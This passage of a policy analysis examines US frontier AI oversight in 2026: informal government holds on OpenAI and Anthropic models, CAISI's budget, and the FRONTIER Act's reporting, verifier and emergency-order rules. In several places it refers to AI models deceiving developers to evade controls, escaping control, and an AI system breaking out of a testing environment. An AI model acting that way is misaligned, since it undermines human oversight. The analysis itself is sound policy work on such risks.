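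In the second case the government used no legal order. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI publicly confirmed the restricted launch but objected to making such vetting the norm. It argued that keeping strong models from ordinary companies and security teams leaves infrastructure more exposed (NBC Palm Springs, 2026, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*). The full release followed in July.

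OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the request was hard to turn down. Two weeks earlier the government had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw its best models, and officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as those.

Two people familiar with the matter then told CNBC that this had become a general practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), published in July, reports that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House "doesn't provide approvals" for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials issue no formal approvals but tell companies which customers to accept.

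In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers as well, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story about another outlet's report. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The request postponed an independent check but didn't delay a public release.

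ARI is therefore right that officials have held back models without publishing their criteria. Its claim that this happens "regularly" is harder to support, since the public record contains one recall and one restricted launch, each lasting weeks, plus anonymous reports of a wider pattern. It contains no evidence that the government has permanently blocked any model.

### CAISI's budget and legal position

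The government's civilian testing office, CAISI, has only a minor part in the June order. The order lists its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among the bodies to consult, but the NSA makes the decisions. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. No statute establishes the office, so a commerce secretary could reorganize or close it. It can test only models that developers agree to provide. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for government review in June, when the White House pressed Meta to do the same.

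On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance Obernolte's bill, which would write the office into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing time.

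Obernolte considers even the larger sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favors more money but wanted to settle the amount later. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

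The bill would make the office harder to abolish, but testing would apparently remain voluntary. The full House does not appear to have voted on it. The budget also matters for other proposals, because the June discussion draft would have sent CAISI the whole industry's reports of critical safety incidents. An office with a few dozen specialists would struggle to investigate many of those reports while also testing new models.

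### Speed and secrecy against enforceable rules

The main advantage of the voluntary system is speed. The administration went from an order to a working framework in 60 days, while the Senate bill has spent more than a year in committee. The order also bases designation on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than the amount of computation used to train it. The NSA could therefore designate a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without waiting for Congress to change a definition.

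There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a detailed public test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But that doesn't justify withholding the procedure, the deadlines or the standards for choosing partners, just as tax authorities publish the tax code even though they keep secret how they select returns for audit.

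Under either approach, the public would learn little about the results. The Senate bill's tests are classified, like the order's, and its formal reports would go to the participating companies. Congress would receive the program's findings and recommendations, which is more than the order provides. The public would still depend on what developers publish voluntarily or under the state laws.

The bill is more enforceable than the order, but only in making developers cooperate. Its fines would deter a company from hiding a model, and a company that expects a poor result could not quietly opt out, which the order allows. Yet the bill would give officials less control over releases than they have already exercised without it. They have restricted two leading companies' models by using an export law written for other purposes and by making a request that was hard to refuse. Axios, citing one source,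 describes the cooperative companies as those "seeking to be in the U.S. government's 'good graces'", and that motive is weakest in the companies that most need checking.

The bill would also create a security risk by letting the Energy Department collect the weights of every leading American model, which would make the department a major target for theft. It contains no specific rules for protecting the weights, whereas the order makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements.

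The voluntary system's worst failing is its lack of due process. When Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic lost the use of two products for 18 days, and there was no published standard it could show it had met. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review of agency actions. OpenAI had even less to challenge, since it had formally agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6. Officials may have had excellent reasons in both cases, but courts, competitors and the public have no way to tell a justified hold from a mistaken or vindictive one.

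ARI proposes that named senior officials should be able to halt a dangerous release or recall a model immediately, but that the order should lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep its restrictions on Anthropic. A judge could then have compared the government's evidence about the jailbreaks with the company's claim that they were minor. The FRONTIER Act would also put statutory limits on such holds.

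## The FRONTIER Act: what developers would have to publish and report

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released that 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed the testing order. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

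Only the first of the draft's four titles dealt with frontier models. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Labor Department would have published employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and the National Science Foundation would have paid for AI lessons and scholarships. Large developers would have had to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work.

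The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, compared with $20 million a year for six years in the separate bill that the House Science Committee approved later that month. However, the center's authority under the draft would have ended after the third year. Much of the draft's text came from existing bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Combining them gave more members a stake in the package but also gave opponents more provisions to object to.

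### Seven weeks of comment

Critics objected immediately, mostly to preemption. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, called it a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI had started running advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the protections were too weak to justify displacing state law. The technology trade group NetChoice supported the general effort but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

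House Democrats were a bigger problem for Trahan. Their commission on AI rejected the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

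The sponsors responded on July 23 by introducing the 74-page FRONTIER Act, which keeps the proposal's part on frontier models and drops nearly everything else. Its sponsors are Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the text, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Houchin pointed to that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment, an incident she said "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

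The frontier rules changed considerably between the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and its *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developers covered | Frontier model and more than $50 million in revenue the year before | Frontier model, whatever the revenue |
| Deadline for ordinary incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
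| Is it an incident if a model deceives its developer to evade controls? | No | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Is it an incident if a model's safeguards fail? | Yes | Not by itself |
| Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Expiry of the transparency duties | After three years | None |
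| Regulator | Director of CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The bill would also let the commerce secretary halt a model by emergency order. It authorizes no money for the new under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Large developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In August, Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the referral as of September. Trahan has since proposed revisions, but the July text remains the version formally before Congress.

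### Three tiers of developer

Any company that trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer." The bill sorts these companies by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. A "large" frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and a company cannot reduce the total by accounting for it differently. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

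Three invented companies, each with a model over the computing threshold, show how this works.

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large |
| Birch | $300 million | $2 billion | Large |
| Cedar | $20 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |

Alder sells a popular chatbot and is subject to every duty in the bill, including continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier. Birch must publish a framework, register and hire an auditor each year, but does not need the licensed verifier.

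Cedar is a research laboratory with rich investors and hardly any customers. It spends six times as much as Birch and could easily have the more dangerous model. But a company has to pass both tests to reach an upper tier, and Cedar fails the revenue test. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it released a model. If it kept its models in-house, it would only have to report the incidents.

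That is still an improvement on the June draft, which would have left Cedar out. Franklin defends the tiers as a way to spare start-ups, and tying duties to spending does that well. The revenue test adds little, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI development can afford to write a safety framework even if it has not yet sold anything.

The tiers also differ from those in the state laws, which depend only on the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in California, New York and Illinois, but not under the FRONTIER Act. Birch, with average revenue of $100 million a year, would be large only under the federal bill.

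The affiliate rule is meant to stop a corporation from putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary, but the definition covers only companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary." Read literally, it would not cover a parent that owns the laboratory directly. A court might well reject that reading, but the definition should still be fixed, which would take only a few added words.

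A more serious problem is that the under secretary, who must review the thresholds at least every two years, can raise the figures for computing, revenue or spending but cannot lower them. There is good reason to allow increases, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models with 10^26 operations, and many of those models will be unremarkable by then.

But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. If they cut it by two-thirds in a year, a dangerous model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 4 × 10^25 next year, and its developer would have no obligations to the government under the bill. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk, taking "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but only Congress could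 lower them, by passing another law. The June draft required yearly recommendations to Congress on updating the definitions, but the July bill dropped that requirement.

### The framework and the transparency report

Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a frontier AI framework and start following it. A company that became a large developer later would have 90 days.

The nine subjects a framework must cover come mostly from the state laws, with two omissions. The federal list has no separate item on the safeguards a developer applies once a model crosses a threshold, although other items mention mitigation. It also lacks the June draft's item on managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

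The bill goes further than any state law in requiring the under secretary to issue regulations within 180 days that set minimum requirements for frameworks, and to review them every year. A company could no longer satisfy the law with whatever promises it chose to make. For example, the regulations could require every framework to include a specific test for loss of control, which would have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI's older policy covered that risk.

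It is less clear what would happen to a company that ignored the minimum requirements. The bill's fines apply to violations of section 4, which lists the nine subjects but doesn't mention the regulations, which come under section 3. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, so the sponsors evidently intend them to be binding. But a company facing a fine of $1 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue that they aren't. If Commerce missed its 180-day deadline, as it missed its March deadline for listing onerous state laws, companies would also have to publish their frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

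Transparency reports would have the same basic contents as under the state laws, along with the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework. A company without a framework would have no such assessments, so Cedar's report could be very short. The summaries would have to be in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare companies' claims.

Developers could delay the public report when they release a model confidentially for security reasons. They would have to send the report to the under secretary first and publish it once they released the model without those restrictions. This exception might have covered Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April, if the partners had agreed to keep it confidential. The exception is sensible because publishing a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could undo the head start that a limited release is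 meant to give defenders.

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit developers from knowingly including false or misleading information in a transparency report, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition would not cover the developer's framework or executives' statements to reporters. New York's prohibition covers misleading claims about catastrophic risk more generally. The FTC could still pursue deceptive claims made outside the report, but only under its existing powers.

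### What the public would not see

Developers could black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The July bill also allowed redactions to protect a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms." That phrase could cover most of a framework, because a framework largely describes how a company prevents risks. A developer might publish the framework's headings and commitments but remove the details needed to judge them.

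A company that redacts text must explain each kind of redaction, keep the original for five years and send the under secretary an unredacted copy, which the June draft did not require. The government could then tell whether a redaction hid a real vulnerability or an embarrassing test result. But section 4 contains no procedure for forcing a company to restore the text, and the bill creates one only for reports by the licensed verifiers.

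The public would also learn little about models that companies use only internally, which may be a laboratory's most capable and can cause harm before anyone outside the company knows they exist. Large developers would have to send the under secretary a confidential quarterly summary on internal use, like the one New York will receive. The June draft would have set up a channel for such information but did not require companies to use it regularly. The government would therefore receive more information than under the draft, but the public would learn less from the framework.

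Starting a year after enactment, large developers would also have to register by filing a disclosure statement nearly identical to New York's. The statement would name a private company's main owners. Developers would have to renew it every year, and a lapse would cost them $10,000 a day. New York requires renewal every two years and charges $1,000 a day.

The under secretary must publish a list of registered companies. The text excludes contact details from the list but is unclear about whether it should include owners. Either way, Cedar's investors would not appear in the registry, even though the government might most want to know who owns a company like Cedar, a privately funded laboratory with no customers.

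### Which events count

Two definitions determine how far the bill reaches. A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
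- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The July text widens the draft by adding cyber weapons, but narrows it by requiring a single incident and excluding falls in share value. Suppose a model acting on its own attacks a payments company. The repairs cost $300 million, and the company's market value drops by $20 billion. Only the $300 million counts, so the attack falls well short of the threshold.

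A **critical safety incident** can be much smaller. The bill lists much the same four kinds of event as the state laws: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer. But unlike the state laws, it counts the first two even if no one is injured or killed.

California concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face was below its reporting threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control. But the bill does not define that term, and a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off. Subramanyam's call for language on containment suggests that at least one sponsor wanted the text to deal with such cases more directly.

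As in New York, a developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred. If Alder's security team found on Monday at 9 a.m. that an intruder had probably copied a model's weights, the report would be due by Thursday at 9 a.m. It would have to include the date, why the event counted as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else that regulations required. Companies could amend their reports later, since three days is often too short to explain what went wrong.

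If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The bill treats this as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so on a literal reading the most urgent incidents would be reported only to law enforcement, and the under secretary, whose office exists to understand such incidents, might not be told. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended this, and they could fix it by requiring both reports.

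Some alarming events would fall outside the definition. Suppose a user gets around a model's safeguards and obtains unpublished instructions for making a nerve agent, but the police arrest him before he makes any. Nobody has accessed or altered the weights, the model has not escaped control or deceived its developer, and no catastrophic harm has occurred. The developer would have nothing to report, even though it had learned that its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Even if the user had killed ten people, the company could argue that this was not the materialization of a catastrophic risk, since the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

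The June draft would have covered the nerve agent case because it counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident. That was too broad. Users constantly get around safeguards, mostly to obtain things like rude jokes, and so many reports of this kind would have made the important ones hard to find. The sponsors removed the category, but they could have kept it for failures that involve weapons.

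### A month of violations

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. The state laws do not make clear whether that would be one violation or thirty. The federal fines also apply to developers in the lowest tier, unlike the main penalties in New York and Illinois.

A $30 million fine is still small for the biggest companies. Alder's revenue averages about $13.3 billion a year, and the fine would be roughly 0.2 percent of that. Birch would lose 30 percent of a year's revenue. Cedar would owe more than it had earned in three years, but only 0.25 percent of what it had spent on AI over the same period. Its AI spending is probably the better measure of what its investors can afford.

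A full year of violations would cost Alder $365 million, or 2.7 percent of its annual revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would be a more serious threat than the penalties to a company of Alder's size. Some companies might be willing to pay the penalties to keep a damaging fact secret, but they could not count on being able to continue once the attorney general went to court.

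State attorneys general could bring the same cases if they had opted in to receive developers' reports, but they would normally have to notify the federal government first. A federal suit over the same violations would prevent a new state suit, or pause one already under way, until the federal case ended. If a judge threw out the federal case without deciding it, the state could resume. This would spare companies from fighting two cases at once, but it would also let an administration on good terms with a developer halt a state's case by filing its own, then settle cheaply.

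### Employees who know of a violation

The size of the fines matters only if someone discovers the violation. Section 4 gives the under secretary no power to demand internal documents or question staff. The annual audits would find some problems. But employees are the people most likely to know about an incident that their company has decided not to report, and an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss it.

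The June draft would have barred employers from punishing an employee or contractor who reported a suspected violation of federal AI law to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a superior. Someone who lost a job for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies included getting the job back and twice the lost pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to make people give up these rights or take their complaints to arbitration.

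The FRONTIER Act includes none of this. The omission is odd because the bill sets up a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. An engineer at Alder who knew that the company was hiding a theft of weights could use it, but the under secretary has to review only the reports that developers submit and may leave those from the public unread. If Alder found out and fired her, the bill would give her no way to get her job back. The sponsors have already written language that would give her one, and it could be added to the bill without changing any of a developer's other duties.

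## The FRONTIER Act: outside auditors and emergency orders

Because the FRONTIER Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, it relies heavily on outsiders to discover what a company hasn't reported. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to continually judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order any frontier developer to stop selling, using or further training it.

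### The yearly compliance audit

The audit rules closely follow those in Illinois, including the ban on fees that depend on the findings and the duty to publish a redacted copy of the report. Birch, the invented developer in the middle tier, could choose any competent auditor, licensed or not, that has worked with experts on frontier model safety.

The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives them the redacted report on request, while another requires the company to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

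### Licensing the verifiers

To become an IVO, an organization would submit a plan to the new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would set out its tests and benchmarks, how it would recommend corrections and check on them, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. An IVO could subcontract specialized work, such as biological testing, but would remain responsible for it.

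The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment. The regulations would have to require IVOs to disclose their funding and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The ban on fees that depend on the findings appears only in the section on compliance audits. A very large developer would have to "retain" an IVO, which in practice means choosing and paying one, and no clause limits the developer's freedom to replace it after a bad report. The under secretary could fill these gaps by regulation.

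An IVO would lose its license if it abandoned its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO could therefore protect itself by recommending many corrections. This would encourage strictness, but a long list of minor suggestions could make the important ones easy to miss.

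The system would start slowly. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that first license, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing regulations would be due on December 28. If the first license followed in July 2028, developers would have until July 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2029.

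Once hired, the IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any important limit on its access.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. In terms of expected value, the model passes if the remaining probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do is less than the expected value of the benefits.

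Suppose Alder, a fictional company that makes a popular chatbot, has a model that brings benefits of $40 billion a year, and a catastrophe would do $20 trillion in harm, including a value for lives lost. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 500. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1 in 2,000 calculates an expected harm of $10 billion and approves the safeguards, while one that estimates it at 1 in 100 calculates $200 billion and rejects them.

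Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart today. Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws or helps a novice with laboratory work, but they can't convert those results into the yearly probability of an event that has never happened. That probability also depends on who gets access to the model, what they intend to do with it and whether the safeguards withstand new attacks.

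Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the IVO model, acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and that testers can't say when they have done enough to call a system safe. She considers this a reason to license private verifiers, since paid work would draw money and talent into a neglected science. She may well be right, but the under secretary would have to certify the first IVOs' methods as adequate while the IVOs were still inventing them.

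The benefits are just as hard to estimate. The definition doesn't specify whether they include a company's profits or only gains to the public. If Alder predicted that its model would help cure a disease, the IVO would have to decide how much weight to give that prediction.

The test also compares total benefits with total risk and ignores the value of one more safeguard, a flaw that better measurement would not fix. Suppose everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 a year. Alder's expected harm would be $20 billion, so the model would pass. A $10 million monitoring system that cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 would prevent $18 billion in expected harm, but Alder could pass without it. Courts in negligence cases often apply a better test by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The bill's test would also let a more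 lucrative model impose more risk on people who get nothing from it.

According to Hadfield, the June draft would instead have had CAISI set the acceptable level of risk, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts.

### When a developer declines a correction

IVOs would also assess how a company uses its models internally. Suppose Alder's IVO finds that the company monitors the models it sells for signs of evading control, but not the models its own engineers use, and recommends monitoring those too.

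On March 1, the IVO sends its report to Alder and the under secretary at the same time. Alder has until March 15, 14 days later, to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation. Within seven days of receiving that reply, and by March 22 at the latest, the IVO must give Alder a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By March 31, 30 days after the report, Alder must send the under secretary its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

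The public might never learn how the matter ended, because Alder would not have to publish its reply or the IVO's opinion of it. The assessment reports and supporting materials that the under secretary receives would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

Alder could also answer on March 15 that it will do nothing, because the monitoring would slow its research. Even if the IVO calls this answer inadequate, Alder owes no penalty as long as it forwards the IVO's opinion and publishes the redacted report by the deadlines.

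In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received, the fines of up to $1 million a day apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access, reply to it, or file and publish the required reports. They also apply if the developer refuses an extra assessment ordered by the under secretary or misrepresents something important in its report to her. No clause requires a developer to make a recommended correction, so the attorney general couldn't get a court order to enforce one. Alder could therefore leave the weakness in place without being fined, although an IVO that overlooked it could lose its license.

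The under secretary might get around this by requiring every framework to include a promise to carry out an IVO's recommendations. A developer that refused would then violate its own framework, which is punishable under section 4. That would work only if courts treated the minimum requirements for frameworks as binding. She must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," but these offer a weaker route, because the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and section 5 sets no fine for a developer that breaks those rules.

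Alder would face some informal pressure. The under secretary could order further assessments to check the correction, the published findings might alarm customers, and injured people could try to use the report in court to show that Alder knew of the danger.

Fathom, the nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model, supports the bill, but the first improvement it lists is giving the government ways to make companies fix known shortcomings before a catastrophe is imminent. The June draft apparently included one, since Hadfield wrote that federal or state attorneys general could have asked a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. Trahan has since proposed letting the government order corrections.

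### An emergency order, day by day

If an IVO determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size. This means the secretary could act against a company like Cedar, the invented research laboratory with rich investors and few customers, even though it would have no IVO.

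Suppose the secretary makes a preliminary determination that one of Alder's models is about to help criminals attack the power grid. That is enough for her to issue a provisional order. She must first give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless she explains in writing that the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when Alder receives it, on June 1 in this example. It can cover training and internal use as well as sales, or only particular customers and uses. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so Alder couldn't avoid it by retraining and renaming the model.

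Alder has ten days, until June 11, to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days, by July 11 if Alder asks on the last day. Alder can see the information the secretary relied on. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but she or an officer she designates also decides whether she has done so.

The provisional order lapses on July 16, after 45 days, or sooner if a week passes after the hearing decision without a final order. To issue a final order, the secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before the provisional order lapses, giving the facts and her main reasons. A final order issued on July 15 would last 90 days, until October 13. She could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. She would have to lift the order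 early if Alder met its conditions or the danger passed.

No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Alder could then sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days, and the order would stay in force in the meantime unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, a standard that usually gives officials wide leeway. The losing side could appeal to the federal appeals court in the same city.

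The bill's procedure is better than the one Anthropic got in June 2026. The company would have received the basis for the order and the right to a hearing, and congressional committees would have received a copy within three days. But the June controls lasted 18 days, and under the bill they could have ended without a judge considering them. The government might not have told the public about them either, since the secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that lapsed.

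ARI's 72-hour rule would make the government go to court much sooner, with little time to assemble evidence about a model that few people understand. But under ARI's plan the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, so early review would add little risk. Forty-five days is a long time for a company to have its main product offline on one official's preliminary view.

Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million a day. If Alder defied a final order for its full 90 days, it could owe $900 million, nearly 7 percent of its average annual revenue. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could also face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison, which would probably deter executives more than the fines.

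How often the secretary could use this power depends on how courts read an odd definition. The act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, this covers a model that poses such a risk today, even if the harm is years away. The secretary could then halt a large share of the most capable models, including one whose developer had declined an important correction. If a court gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning, the secretary would have to wait until the harm was close.

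The secretary would also have to apply any methods she had already published for judging such risks. This would create the wrong incentive, because a secretary who never published any would face fewer constraints.

### The president and the older laws

According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 8 would be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The text expressly includes the president. The section covers any action whose purpose or effect is to suspend, restrict or put conditions on a developer's work with a model, if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. Officials could not rely on another statute unless it specifically mentioned section 8. Restrictions imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the Washington court to block them.

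Congress can generally limit the president in this way, because most presidential power over private companies comes from statutes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president might still claim some independent military power during an actual attack.

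The clause might not have prevented the holds of June 2026. It applies only when the government acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it cited the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. A future secretary could issue the same directive and call it an ordinary export control. The developer would then have to prove that the real reason was different, which would be especially hard if the government gave no reasons.

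The clause would help even less against an informal request, like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Such a request is already unenforceable, and a company that chooses to comply is unlikely to sue.

In another respect, the clause may be too broad. Read literally, it might stop the Pentagon from removing a catastrophically dangerous model from its own computers, since losing a customer limits a developer's deployment. The sponsors could prevent this by exempting the government's own purchases and use.

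### Private verifiers or government examiners

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He argues that today's technical tests would soon be out of date if Congress wrote them into law, whereas licensed verifiers can change their methods as models change. King expects former AI company engineers and insurance experts to set up IVOs and compete for clients. He thinks developers will avoid IVOs known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers may also avoid IVOs known to be strict, and he offers little protection against that except the threat of losing a license.

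Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, together with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the expertise that verifiers would need. Freedman runs Fathom, so the two are promoting their own idea, but the bill would bring a real advantage by giving IVOs access by law. Hadfield notes that small evaluators now depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers.

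ARI wants the government alone to examine every covered developer at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Later, if enough private capacity developed, a government team and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the company in every area of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review, which is a good way to catch a lenient verifier. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, and it would never delegate the judgment of whether a framework is adequate, a task the FRONTIER Act gives to IVOs.

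ARI also objects to the developer's role in the final decision. Its president, Brad Carson, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model. An IVO would weigh them too, but the developer could reject its advice, so Carson is right that the developer would decide in most cases.

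The weakness of ARI's plan is the government's limited capacity. CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 would pay for only a few dozen specialists. ARI itself expects the government could maintain deep expertise but probably could not keep up with the volume of examinations. The under secretary's office would be even weaker at first. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office is established only by one line in the definitions and has no special hiring authority. Unlike the other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation.

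A weak office would also undermine private verification, because officials who can't examine a model themselves will struggle to tell whether a verifier is competent or merely persuasive. The June draft's funding and special hiring powers would be worth restoring under either plan.

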